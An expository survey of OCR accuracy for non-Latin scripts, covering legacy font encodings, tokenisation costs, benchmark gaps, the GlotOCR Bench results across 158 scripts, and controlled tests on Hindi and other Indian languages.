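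Such files can spoil the training data for OCR. Developers often get labels with little effort by extracting the text stored in a PDF and pairing it with a picture of the page. DeepSeek did this, particularly for what it calls "minority languages". In a Kruti Dev file, the picture would show हिन्दी but the label would be *fgUnh*. A careful developer can filter out such pairs, but then can't use those pages for training.

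The problem was still common long after Unicode became standard. *Linguistic Resources for Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili* (2020) describes printed sources in a proprietary encoding that the researchers could convert only imperfectly, which left errors in the finished collection. In *Effectiveness of Mining Audio and Text Pairs from Public Data* (2022), the researchers wanted transcripts of Indian radio bulletins, but standard tools could not extract the text from most of the PDFs. They used OCR instead, which introduced many errors of its own. *Adapting the Tesseract Open-Source OCR Engine for Tamil and Sinhala Legacy Fonts* (2021) reports that the usual PDF tools failed on Sri Lankan government documents in Tamil and Sinhala because the font encodings were unknown, so the researchers there also had to use OCR.

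Unicode added the Burmese script in 1999 but revised it heavily until 2008, by which time a font called Zawgyi had appeared. Zawgyi uses Unicode's Burmese code points differently from the standard, and it was the most popular font on Burmese websites until 2019. Text from those sites therefore mixes two ways of storing the same words. If the reference text for an OCR test is in Zawgyi, an engine that outputs correct Unicode will appear to make mistakes.

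These cases show that old encodings destroy usable text, but not how much they reduce an engine's accuracy. Early inclusion in Unicode does not ensure good OCR. Odia has also been in Unicode since 1991, but engines read it much less accurately than Hindi.

### Tokenisation

Vision-language models produce transcriptions as tokens, and text in some scripts requires many more tokens than the same text in English. UTF-8, the usual format for storing text, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for a Devanagari character. Most current tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, start from single bytes and merge the sequences that occur most often in their training text. If most of that text is English, common English words become single tokens while Devanagari stays in small pieces. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi") has six Unicode characters and takes 18 bytes, so it can become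 anywhere from one to 18 tokens.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 English sentences and their translations into Indian languages. The table shows how many tokens each language needed for every English token. Sarvam is an Indian company that designs its models for Indian languages.

| Language | Script | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
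| Hindi | Devanagari | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo | Latin | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Developers decide which text a tokeniser learns from and how to divide its vocabulary among languages, so the script does not fix the number of tokens, as the differences between the columns show. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) cites a 37-character Odia sentence that takes 21 tokens in one tokeniser and 99 in another with a vocabulary of the same size. The second tokeniser uses almost one token per byte.

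Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, so these ratios affect prices. Petrov and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia and colleagues examined the resulting costs for speakers of 22 languages. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-4o and handling 100,000 chats a month would cost about 56,600 rupees in English, 89,100 in Hindi and 283,600 in Odia. They assumed the length of the chats, so the ratios are more informative than the totals. Their company, Havon AI, has its own tokeniser, but they compared only public ones.

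With OCR the difference in price should be smaller, because a picture of a page costs the same to send whatever its language. Only the transcription grows. The extra tokens do make transcription slower. Faraz and colleagues measured about 0.125 seconds before the first token and 0.004 seconds for each token after that, which gives

time in seconds ≈ 0.125 + 0.004 × number of tokens

Their model needs 1.4 tokens for an English word, 4.8 for a Hindi word and 13.2 for a Telugu word. By their calculation, 200 words would take 1.3 seconds in English, 4.0 in Hindi and 10.8 in Telugu.

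More tokens could also mean more mistakes. If all tokens were equally difficult and a model chose each one correctly 99.9% of the time, it would have a 76% chance of transcribing the 200 English words perfectly and a 7% chance with the Telugu ones. But many of the extra tokens are easy. Every Telugu character starts with the same byte, for instance, so a model that writes Telugu byte by byte will rarely get that byte wrong.

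Faraz and colleagues' results do not suggest that needing more tokens per word greatly reduces accuracy. Telugu needed the most tokens per word of the nine Indian languages they compared, yet it was the only one in which their model beat every rival. The model also read Kannada, which needed 11.2 tokens per word, more accurately than Hindi. The test pages differed between languages, so this is not a controlled comparison. Settling the question would require comparing two models that differ only in their tokenisers.

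Tokenisation cannot explain the gaps in classical engines at all, because they do not write in tokens.

### Benchmarks

Developers compare OCR models on public benchmarks, which are shared sets of test pages. OmniDocBench, a prominent one, consists of English and Chinese documents, and olmOCR-Bench focuses on English. Kargaran and colleagues found that even the benchmarks with more languages cover few scripts. A developer can therefore top a leaderboard without testing their model on Hindi.

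Good results on these benchmarks do not guarantee good results elsewhere. The makers of Unlimited-OCR reported that it beat DeepSeek-OCR by 6 points on OmniDocBench. On Singh's clean Hindi images, that lead nearly disappeared, and which model was better depended on the measure. DeepSeek-OCR had the higher chrF++ (93.8 against 91.0), while Unlimited-OCR had a slightly lower CER (3.2% against 3.6%).

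It is harder to show that benchmarks cause developers to neglect other languages. DeepSeek trained mainly on Chinese and English, the two languages of OmniDocBench. But there are also an enormous number of PDFs in both languages, and DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so it might have made the same choice without the benchmark.

Benchmarks are also short of data. Singh could not find a good public collection of scanned Hindi sentences with reliable transcriptions, and instead tested on scans of single words and short phrases from Sanskrit books.

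### Cost and expected revenue

The computing for a first engine can be cheap. Iqbal and colleagues trained their Kashmiri engine on modest hardware that included an RTX 3050, a graphics card for ordinary home computers. Supporting a language in a commercial product costs more, because the company needs people who can read that language to check the results, test each update and handle complaints. That may be why Google regularly evaluates only some of the languages on its Cloud Vision list.

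When makers mention cost, they usually describe it as a limit on the whole system. Faraz and colleagues list it with speed and reliability among the strict constraints on commercial OCR in India. Tokenisation adds to the cost. If a company charges by the page, a Telugu page that takes eight times as long to transcribe as an English one brings in the same money but needs much more computing.

Some of the demand also comes from people with small budgets. In *IndicLLMSuite*, Khan, Mehta and colleagues (2024) built a large collection of text in Indian languages, partly by running OCR on documents. They thank Google for a grant that helped them use Cloud Vision, and two Indian philanthropic organisations for funding the wider project.

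The number of speakers does not determine which languages a company covers, since Google puts Urdu on the same level as Esperanto. Expected revenue might explain more, since companies and governments buy far more OCR in some languages than in others. But a language with few paying customers often has few digital documents too, so it is hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of data. When OCR.space withdrew Hindi, it cited poor results, not weak demand.

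### Which causes experiments have demonstrated

Training data is the best-supported explanation, because Pipatanakul changed the data and kept the model the same. That experiment covered only Thai, which the model could already partly read. For scripts that models cannot read at all, the main evidence is a correlation. Kargaran and colleagues grouped scripts by how common they are on the web and found that accuracy fell sharply between the middle group and the least common group. Rare scripts also have fewer fonts, benchmarks and paying customers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these factors from the effect of scarce training data.

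Experiments have also shown that a lack of fonts hurts recognition of Thai handwriting, and that settings unsuited to Nastaliq hurt recognition of Kashmiri. Measurements show that tokenisation increases processing time and cost, but they do not establish that it reduces accuracy. Old encodings have demonstrably kept text out of training collections, though their effect on OCR accuracy is unknown. The arguments about benchmarks and revenue are plausible but rest on circumstantial evidence.

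All these experiments measured how well an engine reads, but companies decide which languages to offer. Better data would make it easier for Google to add Santali, though the company would still have to decide that the work was worth doing.

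## Controlled tests across 158 scripts

GlotOCR Bench, which Kargaran and colleagues released in April 2026, is the widest test so far of what OCR models can read, as opposed to what companies list as supported. It covers 158 of the 172 scripts then in Unicode. The leading model accurately transcribed 95.3% of sentences in the Latin script, 82.7% in nine fairly common scripts and 7.7% in the remaining 148.

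The last figure is an average over scripts, not over people. The 148 scripts range from Bengali, used to write a language with more than 200 million speakers, to Linear B, which Greek scribes stopped using over 3,000 years ago. The model read some of these scripts very well but could not read most of them at all.

### How the benchmark works

Kargaran and colleagues collected 16,375 sentences of real text, mostly from datasets for identifying languages. They took up to 100 sentences for most scripts, but more for those used to write the most languages, with 4,000 for Latin and 400 each for Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari and Chinese characters.

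A program then drew each sentence twice. The clean version puts the text on a plain white background with a tilt of at most one degree. The degraded version imitates an old page, with a scanned paper texture, faded and missing ink, lower resolution and corners shifted so that the page is no longer rectangular. Fonts listed as covering a script sometimes cannot draw all of its characters, so the program rejected any font that could not draw the whole sentence. The researchers also inspected ten images per script. For rare scripts that no text editor displays reliably, they compared the images with the Unicode charts character by character.

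The tests covered fourteen vision-language models. Twelve are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other two, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, are available only as online services. Each model received an instruction to transcribe the text in the image without commentary, with no hint about the script.

The researchers divided the scripts into three tiers by how common they are on the web. Latin is the only high-resource script. The nine mid-resource scripts are Arabic, Chinese, Cyrillic, Devanagari, Greek, Hebrew, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The other 148 are low-resource. The table gives Acc@5 on clean images, which is the percentage of sentences within the 5% error limit. Each script counts equally within its tier.

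| Model | Latin | 9 mid-resource scripts | 148 low-resource scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 95.3 | 82.7 | 7.7 |
| dots.mocr | 93.1 | 78.1 | 7.7 |
| dots.ocr | 91.8 | 78.3 | 7.7 |
| HunyuanOCR | 85.3 | 73.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.5 | 67.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 76.2 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
| GLM-OCR | 89.5 | 29.8 | 0.0 |
| Average of all fourteen | 87.6 | 60.0 | 2.3 |

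A model's score on Latin script poorly predicts its scores on other scripts. GLM-OCR matched Qwen3-VL-8B on Latin but scored less than half as much on the middle tier. GLM-OCR did well on Japanese (92%) and Chinese (82%) but accurately transcribed only 0.2% of the Devanagari sentences, even though everything it wrote for them was in Devanagari.

Even in Latin script, Gemini transcribed only 86.0% of sentences without any error. Many models misread unusual Latin letters, such as the Icelandic þ, as the common letters they resemble. Scores also varied between languages that share a script, most of all among those written in Arabic script.

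### What the 7.7% average contains

Kargaran and colleagues calculate a tier's score by averaging the scores of its scripts. Gemini's scores on the 148 low-resource scripts add up to 1,138, for an average of 7.7. A model that scored a perfect 100 on eleven of these scripts and 0 on the rest would have nearly the same average, 7.4.

Gemini's results come close to that pattern. It scored above zero on 18 of the 148 scripts, and at least 72% on 11 of those 18: Armenian, Georgian, Gujarati, Gurmukhi, Kannada, Lao, Malayalam, Odia, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. It did not transcribe any sentence accurately in the other 130 scripts.

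The eleven scripts average 87%, which is higher than Gemini's average for the middle tier. Tamil, at 99%, is far ahead of Arabic (59%), Hebrew (61%) and Thai (68%), though all three are in the tier above it. The researchers suggest that the sharp drop between the middle and low tiers occurs because models either have enough training exposure to a script or do not. Their script-by-script results fit that idea, but the sharpest drop is inside the low tier, between a small group of scripts in modern use and the rest. How common a script is on the web is evidently only a rough guide to whether a model has learned it.

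The next table shows Acc@5 for eight of the low-resource scripts with the most users. The last column gives the share of GPT-4.1's outputs that were in the correct script, whether or not the text was right.

| Script | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | dots.ocr | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, correct script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 99 | 88 | 73 | 100 |
| Gujarati | 98 | 95 | 48 | 100 |
| Telugu | 92 | 93 | 20 | 100 |
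| Sinhala | 74 | 89 | 1 | 100 |
| Bengali | 63 | 73 | 27 | 99 |
| Burmese | 32 | 13 | 0 | 99 |
| Khmer | 28 | 6 | 0 | 100 |
| Ethiopic (Amharic, Tigrinya) | 19 | 65 | 0 | 100 |

Gemini averages 63% on these eight, about eight times its score for the whole tier, and GPT-4.1 averages 21%. Someone with a page of Gujarati can therefore expect good results from some models, despite the 7.7% figure. But no model got more than 28% of the Khmer sentences right, or more than 32% of the Burmese ones.

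No model is best for every script. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 scored 98% on Tamil but 1% on Devanagari. On Tibetan, it scored 81% and Gemini scored 19%. Gemini read 82% of the Odia sentences and dots.ocr read none, but dots.ocr scored 69% on Thaana, the script of the Maldives, where Gemini scored zero. These results suggest that a model's coverage depends on which scripts its developers included in training, as well as on how much text exists in each.

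A user who picked the best model for each script could get at least half the sentences right in 25 of the 158 scripts. Gemini alone reaches that level in 22. These counts agree with what Kargaran and colleagues report in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, that the best models are limited to fewer than thirty scripts.

At the other extreme, no model produced output in the right script for 103 scripts. Many of these are ancient, such as Linear A and Ugaritic. Others are in daily use, including N'Ko, which West Africans use for the Manding languages, Adlam, which many Fulani speakers use, and Ol Chiki, the script of Santali. When given Ol Chiki, the models most often wrote Latin or Sinhala letters.

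Some scripts fall between these extremes, where a model can identify the script but not read it. Gemini answered in Meetei Mayek, a script for Manipuri, 97% of the time and in Cherokee 88% of the time, but no sentence in either script met the 5% limit.

### Silent and confident failure

A model that cannot read an image can return nothing, or it can return text that is not on the page. Kargaran and colleagues call an empty answer "silent", although software engineers often use "silent failure" for the opposite case, an error that nobody notices. In a confident failure, the model returns fluent text that is not on the page, with no sign of doubt. "Confident" describes how the output looks to a reader, since the researchers did not measure the probabilities that the models gave to their answers.

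They put every output into one of four groups, and averaged the rates over all 158 scripts.

| Model | Empty | Wrong script | Artifacts | Correct script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dots.ocr | 42.1% | 38.3% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| dots.mocr | 16.3% | 50.2% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 3.6% | 63.7% | 26.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.5% | 70.2% | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.9% | 72.1% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
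| olmOCR-2 | 0.0% | 81.7% | 3.9% | 14.4% |
| Average of all fourteen | 6.0% | 68.4% | 13.1% | 12.5% |

These averages also give Linear B the same weight as Bengali, so they describe results for a typical Unicode script rather than a typical user's page. On Tamil, Gemini never used the wrong script.

When the model writes in the wrong script, it usually writes in Latin, Arabic or Devanagari. Sometimes the wrong script is closely related to the one in the image, as when the model writes Greek for Coptic or Devanagari for Newa, a script of Nepal. In other cases the two are unrelated, as with Adlam, which most often came out as Thai.

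Of the fourteen models, only dots.ocr often returned nothing. When its output was not in the right script, it was blank half the time. Its accuracy on low-resource scripts is the same as Gemini's, but it would cause less trouble for a library scanning unidentified manuscripts, because software can find every blank page and send it to a person. Gemini would fill the catalogue with invented text, so searches would return manuscripts that do not contain the search terms.

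The newer dots.mocr returned nothing for 16.3% of images, compared with 42.1% for dots.ocr, but it produced more artifacts and more text in the wrong script, with no gain in low-resource accuracy. Kargaran and colleagues do not explain the change.

Benchmarks may give developers little reason to prevent invented text. Acc@5 counts an empty answer and a page of invented text as equally wrong. The Buddhist Digital Resource Center's *Tibetan OCR Leaderboard* ranks systems on 472 pages and counts any skipped page as a complete error, even if the system was designed to skip such pages. This stops a system from raising its score by attempting only easy pages, but it also means that a system gains nothing by leaving a page blank when it cannot read it. A score that penalised invented text more than a blank would reward systems for leaving unreadable pages blank, as the library needs them to.

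When a user knows which script to expect, a simple program can catch output in the wrong one, because Unicode assigns a script to every letter. This check can't catch transcription errors in the right script. GPT-4.1 returned Khmer characters for all 100 Khmer images but transcribed none of them accurately. Those outputs are listed under "correct script" in the table above, and only someone who reads Khmer would notice the errors.

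A related error can occur between languages that share a script. Iqbal and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that a model trained on Urdu may turn an unclear Kashmiri letter into whatever Urdu text was most frequent in its training, which would put real Urdu words on a Kashmiri page.

Classical engines make different errors from vision-language models. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five vision-language models with two classical engines, Tesseract and Kraken, on scans of old Greek and Arabic books. All five models occasionally put Latin letters in Arabic lines, and some got stuck repeating text. Neither classical engine did either, but Tesseract still had the highest median error rate on Arabic, at 24.6%. Kraken, which had been trained on similar books, had the lowest, at 3.1%.

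Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested how much each system relies on knowledge of the language. They scrambled characters in the text, rendered it as clear images and asked for an exact transcription. On the most heavily scrambled Greek, median error rates rose by 13 to 42 percentage points for the vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for the classical engines. The models were probably correcting nonsense into plausible Greek, although unfamiliar letter sequences may also have been harder to read.

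Blocking every token that contains letters from the wrong script did not fix the models' recognition errors. In Greek, all five models did worse, and the median error rate of Qwen3-VL-8B rose by 62 points. In Arabic, the restriction barely affected four models but made the fifth much worse. The results may have been worse for Greek partly because fewer tokens remained after the blocking. One model had 769 left for Greek, compared with 4,197 for Arabic.

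### Telling GPT-4.1 what it was looking at

A model that writes Arabic script when shown Thaana may have mistaken one script for the other. To test this, Kargaran and colleagues told GPT-4.1 the language, script and characters used in each image. They left out sentences shorter than ten characters, because the list of characters would have nearly revealed the text.

The average gain across 149 scripts was 0.7 percentage points. Scores rose in 21 scripts, fell in three and did not change in the rest. Chinese, Cyrillic and Thai improved most clearly, and GPT-4.1 could already read all three. Scores for Coptic and Old Italic, an ancient alphabet, rose from almost zero to between 5% and 10%.

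Naming the script is therefore not enough to let GPT-4.1 read most of these scripts. The Khmer results support the same conclusion without any hint, since the model had already identified the script every time.

The experiment has three limitations. Acc@5 can hide progress, because a model whose error rate fell from 90% to 40% would still score zero. The researchers tried the hint on only one model. The result cannot distinguish a shortage of training images in the script from a shortage of plain text in it.

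In the later *MUDIDI* study, Setiawan, Khishigsuren and colleagues (2026) found much the same with stronger models. They tested the models on scanned pages from 30 dictionaries, with and without the source language's alphabet. Adding the alphabet changed the average error rates of the Gemini, GPT and Claude models by no more than about two percentage points. It helped most with cuneiform, where it cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate from 88% to 63%, which is still far too high to be useful. Setiawan and colleagues supplied the alphabets as text and note that pictures of the letters might work better.

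### Small samples, sideways Mongolian and lenient scoring

For 68 of the 158 scripts, Kargaran and colleagues found fewer than 100 sentences or words, and for eleven they found fewer than ten. Two scripts have a single item each. How much this matters depends on the size of the sample. If a model can read a share p of the text in a script, the chance that it fails on all n items is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that could read a fifth of all sentences would still fail all three items in Sora Sompeng, a script from eastern India, about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The chance of failing every item is under 4% with 15 items and practically zero with 100. A zero on one of the smallest samples is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read the script. But all fourteen models failed even to produce the right script for nearly all of these 68 scripts, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the results for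 the whole group.

Samples of 100 are large enough to distinguish 98% from 6%, but too small to rank models with similar scores reliably. Gemini's 63% on Bengali has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so dots.ocr's 73% does not prove that it reads Bengali better.

Some of the test material is also unnatural. For scripts with little digital text, the researchers converted text from other scripts. The drawing program also could not handle vertical writing, so it laid out Mongolian horizontally, although readers in Inner Mongolia see it in columns. No model recognised it, but that result is not good evidence about real Mongolian pages. The researchers suggest that Mongolian drawn this way looks like Arabic, whose letters also join, but the per-script results in their appendix list Chinese characters as the most common output.

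Generous scoring, on the other hand, raises the results. The researchers also score each output in reverse and keep the best result, so a model that wrote Hebrew backwards would get full credit for text that a screen reader could not pronounce. The scoring also ignores missing spaces, which would matter to anyone searching for a word. Harsh marking therefore does not explain the models' failures on rare scripts, and a user would find some of the better scores optimistic.

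Clean images also inflate the scores. When Kargaran and colleagues ran the six best models on degraded versions, every model did worse in every tier. On Latin, GPT-4.1 lost 13.8% of its score and olmOCR-2 lost 19.7%. That would bring them to about 72% and 73%, nearly erasing olmOCR-2's seven-point lead on clean images. The middle tier lost more points than Latin did. The wear in these images was simulated, and real scans have other problems.

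### Systems that the benchmark left out

All fourteen systems tested in GlotOCR Bench are vision-language models, so its results don't show how well classical engines such as Tesseract and Google's Cloud Vision perform. Those engines may do better in some of the scripts where the newer models fail. In tests by Ignat and colleagues, Google's engine read about nine in ten characters correctly on artificial pages of Khmer and Burmese. Most sentences with that many mistakes would fail Acc@5, but many searches of the text would still work.

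The strongest general-purpose models of 2026 are also missing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small model that Google built to be cheap and fast, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Kargaran and colleagues planned to add more systems to an online leaderboard, but most of those they named were specialised OCR models. The dataset's page showed no scores in August 2026, and no later results appear to be public. On that page, Kargaran and colleagues allow others to use the images for testing but not for training.

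Kargaran and colleagues compare their rankings with those of one other benchmark, socOCRbench, which tests models on the kinds of documents that social scientists use, from several regions of the world. They report that both benchmarks rank models in broadly the same order, which is some reassurance that the rankings do not depend entirely on artificial images. But the socOCRbench test set is private, so outsiders cannot check it. It was also not designed to compare scripts, so it cannot show whether a model that fails on artificial images of Khmer text also fails on Khmer books.

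The dictionary study gives a better idea of what stronger models can do. Setiawan and colleagues took three pages from each book, most of them from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and scored each script separately. The table shows the error rate for visible characters when the models had no alphabet list. Like CER, this rate can exceed 100%.

| Language and script | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
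|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, 1828 | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Gujarati, 1863 | 6% | 7% | 15% |
| Circassian in Arabic letters, 1854 | 80% | 48% | 91% |
| Assyrian in cuneiform, 1868 | 88% | 100% | 124% |

The Bengali and Gujarati results are impressive for pages that old. A familiar script does not guarantee accurate recognition, however. The Circassian results were poor, perhaps because its speakers gave up Arabic letters in the early twentieth century and left little text in that script for a model to learn from.

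The samples are small, with only 498 visible characters of Gujarati. The method may also favour Google's models, because language experts made the reference text by correcting drafts from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model that repeated a mistake they missed would be marked correct. The study covers 20 scripts, but none of the 103 for which every model in GlotOCR Bench failed to produce the right letters. It is therefore still unknown whether the strongest models of 2026 can read Ol Chiki or N'Ko.

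## Controlled tests on Hindi and other Indian languages

Kargaran and colleagues tested 158 scripts with artificial images, so their results cannot show how well a model reads real pages in any one script. In June 2026 Singh tested ten systems on Devanagari alone, using artificial images of Hindi sentences and scans of old books. Every system scored at least 91 out of 100 on the clean artificial images, but scores on the scans ranged from 10 to 86. Other researchers tested Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu and several more Indian languages in 2025 and 2026, and some of their results conflict with Singh's.

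### Hindi sentences drawn with fonts

Singh took 100 Hindi sentences from FLORES, a public collection for testing machine translation, and turned them into images using five fonts. He then made three damaged copies of each image: one blurred, one with random noise on 6% of its pixels, and one shrunk to 45% of its size and enlarged again so that it lost detail.

The test covered one classical engine (EasyOCR), five vision-language models that anyone can download (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3-VL-8B, olmOCR-7B, DeepSeek-OCR and Unlimited-OCR) and four commercial services (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Mistral OCR). To limit costs, Singh did not run the commercial services on the damaged images.

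His main measure was chrF++, which counts the short sequences that the output shares with the correct text. The sequences are runs of one to six characters and of one or two words. Precision (P) is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the correct text. Recall (R) is the share of the correct text's sequences that also occur in the output. The standard formula averages each over the different lengths and gives more weight to recall:

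chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

A perfect transcription scores 100, but the score falls quickly because one wrong character causes a mismatch in every sequence that contains it. If an engine misreads the fifth letter of a ten-letter word, the CER is 10% but chrF++ is only about 41. A chrF++ of 58 therefore does not mean that an engine read 58% of the characters correctly.

On the clean images, all ten systems scored between 91 and 98, with CERs between 0.8% and 3.9%. Singh concludes that clean rendered text does not separate the systems, but that depends on the systems and the measure. Kargaran and colleagues also used clean rendered Devanagari, and their models' Acc@5 scores differed widely: 93.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 71.5% for olmOCR-2, 65.8% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. FLORES has also been public for years, so some of Singh's models may have seen its sentences in training.

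### One image that ruined an average

Damage to the images made little difference to most systems. EasyOCR's CER rose from 2.8% to 3.1% at worst, and Qwen3-VL-8B's never exceeded 1.6%. DeepSeek-OCR had a CER of 3.4% on the noisy images, but 51.9% on the low-resolution ones and 111.8% on the blurred ones.

Those last two figures suggest that DeepSeek-OCR cannot read blurred Hindi. Yet its median CER on the blurred images was 1.5%, the lowest of the six systems that Singh ran on them. The high average came from two runaway repetitions. The longer one was 71.6 times the correct length, which means a CER of at least 7,060%. Divided among 100 images, that single failure adds 70.6 percentage points to the average. Singh gives the average CER per image as 73.7%, so one image accounts for about 96% of it. (The figure of 111.8% is higher because it pools the characters from all the images, which gives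 longer sentences more weight.)

A median has the opposite weakness, because it would hardly change if ten images failed instead of two. Singh therefore also reports the catastrophic rate, the share of images with a CER above 50%. For DeepSeek-OCR, this was 2% on blurred images and 3% on low-resolution ones. At 2%, a library that scanned 10,000 blurred lines would get about 200 useless transcriptions, though two failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Unlimited-OCR has a rule that stops it from repeating phrases, and its longest output on the blurred images was only 3.8 times the correct length.

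### From rendered text to real scans

For real images, Singh used 300 scans of historical print from the Sanskrit-OCR-Typed collection. The last three columns of the table refer to these scans.

| System | chrF++, clean Hindi | chrF++, scans | Median CER | Catastrophic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.5 | 86.3 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Mistral OCR | 97.6 | 77.6 | 0.0% | 8.0% |
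| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.9 | 75.2 | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.5 | 58.5 | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| EasyOCR | 93.6 | 58.3 | 16.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.3 | 45.4 | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| olmOCR-7B | 93.4 | 40.5 | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| Unlimited-OCR | 91.0 | 24.7 | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 93.8 | 10.4 | 100.0% | 89.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same on clean Hindi but were 28 points apart on the scans. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is free and runs on a single graphics card, beat GPT-5.5 by 17 points. Singh infers that how well a model reads English documents is a poor guide to how well it reads Devanagari.

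GPT-5.5 did no better on chrF++ than EasyOCR, a much older design. But EasyOCR failed catastrophically more than three times as often, and its output was on average 30% shorter than the correct text. Someone correcting the results by hand would probably prefer GPT-5.5. Mistral OCR's average is also misleading, since its mean CER was 90.7% even though it transcribed at least half of the scans perfectly.

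Unlike the rendered sentences, the scans are in Sanskrit, use old type, and each show only a word or a short phrase. An engine set up for Hindi may wrongly "correct" a Sanskrit word, and a model built to read whole pages may read a tiny image poorly. Singh acknowledges the second problem, which could explain much of DeepSeek-OCR's sharp decline on the scans. He argues that it cannot fully explain the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5, since both received the same short images. Because the test had one author, one run and 300 scans, the large gaps are more reliable than the exact ranking.

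*Adapting Vision-Language Models for Hindi OCR*, by Bhattacharyya, Ghosh and colleagues, gives a better idea of what to expect from a Hindi book. On 150 printed Hindi pages containing 47,587 words, Google's OCR read 87.4% of the words correctly, Microsoft's Azure 87.2%, and Surya, a free OCR toolkit, 83.7%. The two commercial engines got about one word in eight wrong, although they read at least 96% of the characters correctly. These results are worse than the clean sentences would suggest, but much better than most of those on the Sanskrit scans.

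### Numerals, conjuncts and dots

Singh also sorted the errors that four systems made on the clean Hindi sentences, leaving out runaway repetition.

| Type of error | EasyOCR | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Unlimited-OCR | DeepSeek-OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 69 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Conjuncts | 3 | 37 | 68 | 33 |
| Vowel signs | 13 | 15 | 44 | 24 |
| Nukta | 4 | 31 | 48 | 51 |
| Nasal dot | 7 | 21 | 30 | 13 |
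| Look-alike characters | 73 | 84 | 45 | 21 |
| All errors, including other types | 197 | 203 | 255 | 158 |

EasyOCR often wrote a Devanagari digit such as २ as the Western digit 2, or misread it altogether. It also had trouble with punctuation, including the danda (।), the upright stroke that ends a Hindi sentence. The three vision-language models handled digits well but made many more mistakes in conjuncts and in the nukta, a dot under a letter that marks a different sound, as in ज (*ja*) and ज़ (*za*). The difference between the systems was less clear for vowel signs, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B made only two more errors than EasyOCR.

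Some of these errors matter more than others. A short program can convert Western digits back to Devanagari ones if the engine read the number correctly. Many Hindi writers leave out the nukta, so a model that relies on patterns from its Hindi training text may leave it out too, and most readers would still understand the word. Some of the errors in conjuncts and nasal dots could be alternative spellings, such as हिंदी for हिन्दी, but Singh does not count these separately. He notes that many of the "look-alike" errors are differences in punctuation, such as a full stop in place of a danda. Several systems also confused letters that do look alike, including ब and व (*ba* and *va*), and म and भ (*ma* and *bha*).

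EasyOCR's success with conjuncts does not extend to all classical engines. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) reports that Tesseract drops the virama and so splits a conjunct into separate consonants. The study used 20,000 sentences from Hindi and Marathi news, and the uncorrected OCR text had word error rates of 36% for Hindi and 35% for Marathi. *Exploring Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer via Transliteration-Based MLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that Tesseract and Gemini both had trouble with conjuncts and vowel signs when extracting text in Chakma, a language of Bangladesh and north-eastern India, from pages in Bengali letters. Singh's table is therefore better evidence about four particular systems than about classical engines and vision-language models in general.

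### Scanned books in ten languages

*IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025), from the Indian AI company Krutrim, is the widest test on real Indian pages. It contains 876 scans in ten languages from Wikisource, a free online library whose volunteers type out old books. It includes only pages that the volunteers had proofread and verified.

The researchers score each page by the number of edits needed to correct the output, as a percentage of the length of the output or the correct text, whichever is longer. They call this a similarity, but lower is better. They chose this measure because it cannot exceed 100%. Meta's LLaMA-4 sometimes repeated text until it reached its length limit, which produced word error rates of around 2,500% in Malayalam.

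The table gives character-level scores. The figures for Surya and Nanonets-OCR2-3B, a small vision-language model built for documents, come from a second paper, in which Faraz and colleagues tested nine of the ten languages.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Surya | Nanonets-OCR2-3B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 1.8 | 4.3 | 15.9 | 37.9 |
| Tamil | 3.0 | 7.7 | 78.8 | 43.4 |
| Bengali | 4.0 | 12.6 | 12.4 | 32.7 |
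| Kannada | 4.4 | 6.4 | 93.1 | 69.8 |
| Punjabi | 5.0 | 7.3 | 82.8 | 40.7 |
| Hindi | 5.9 | 8.4 | 16.8 | 35.5 |
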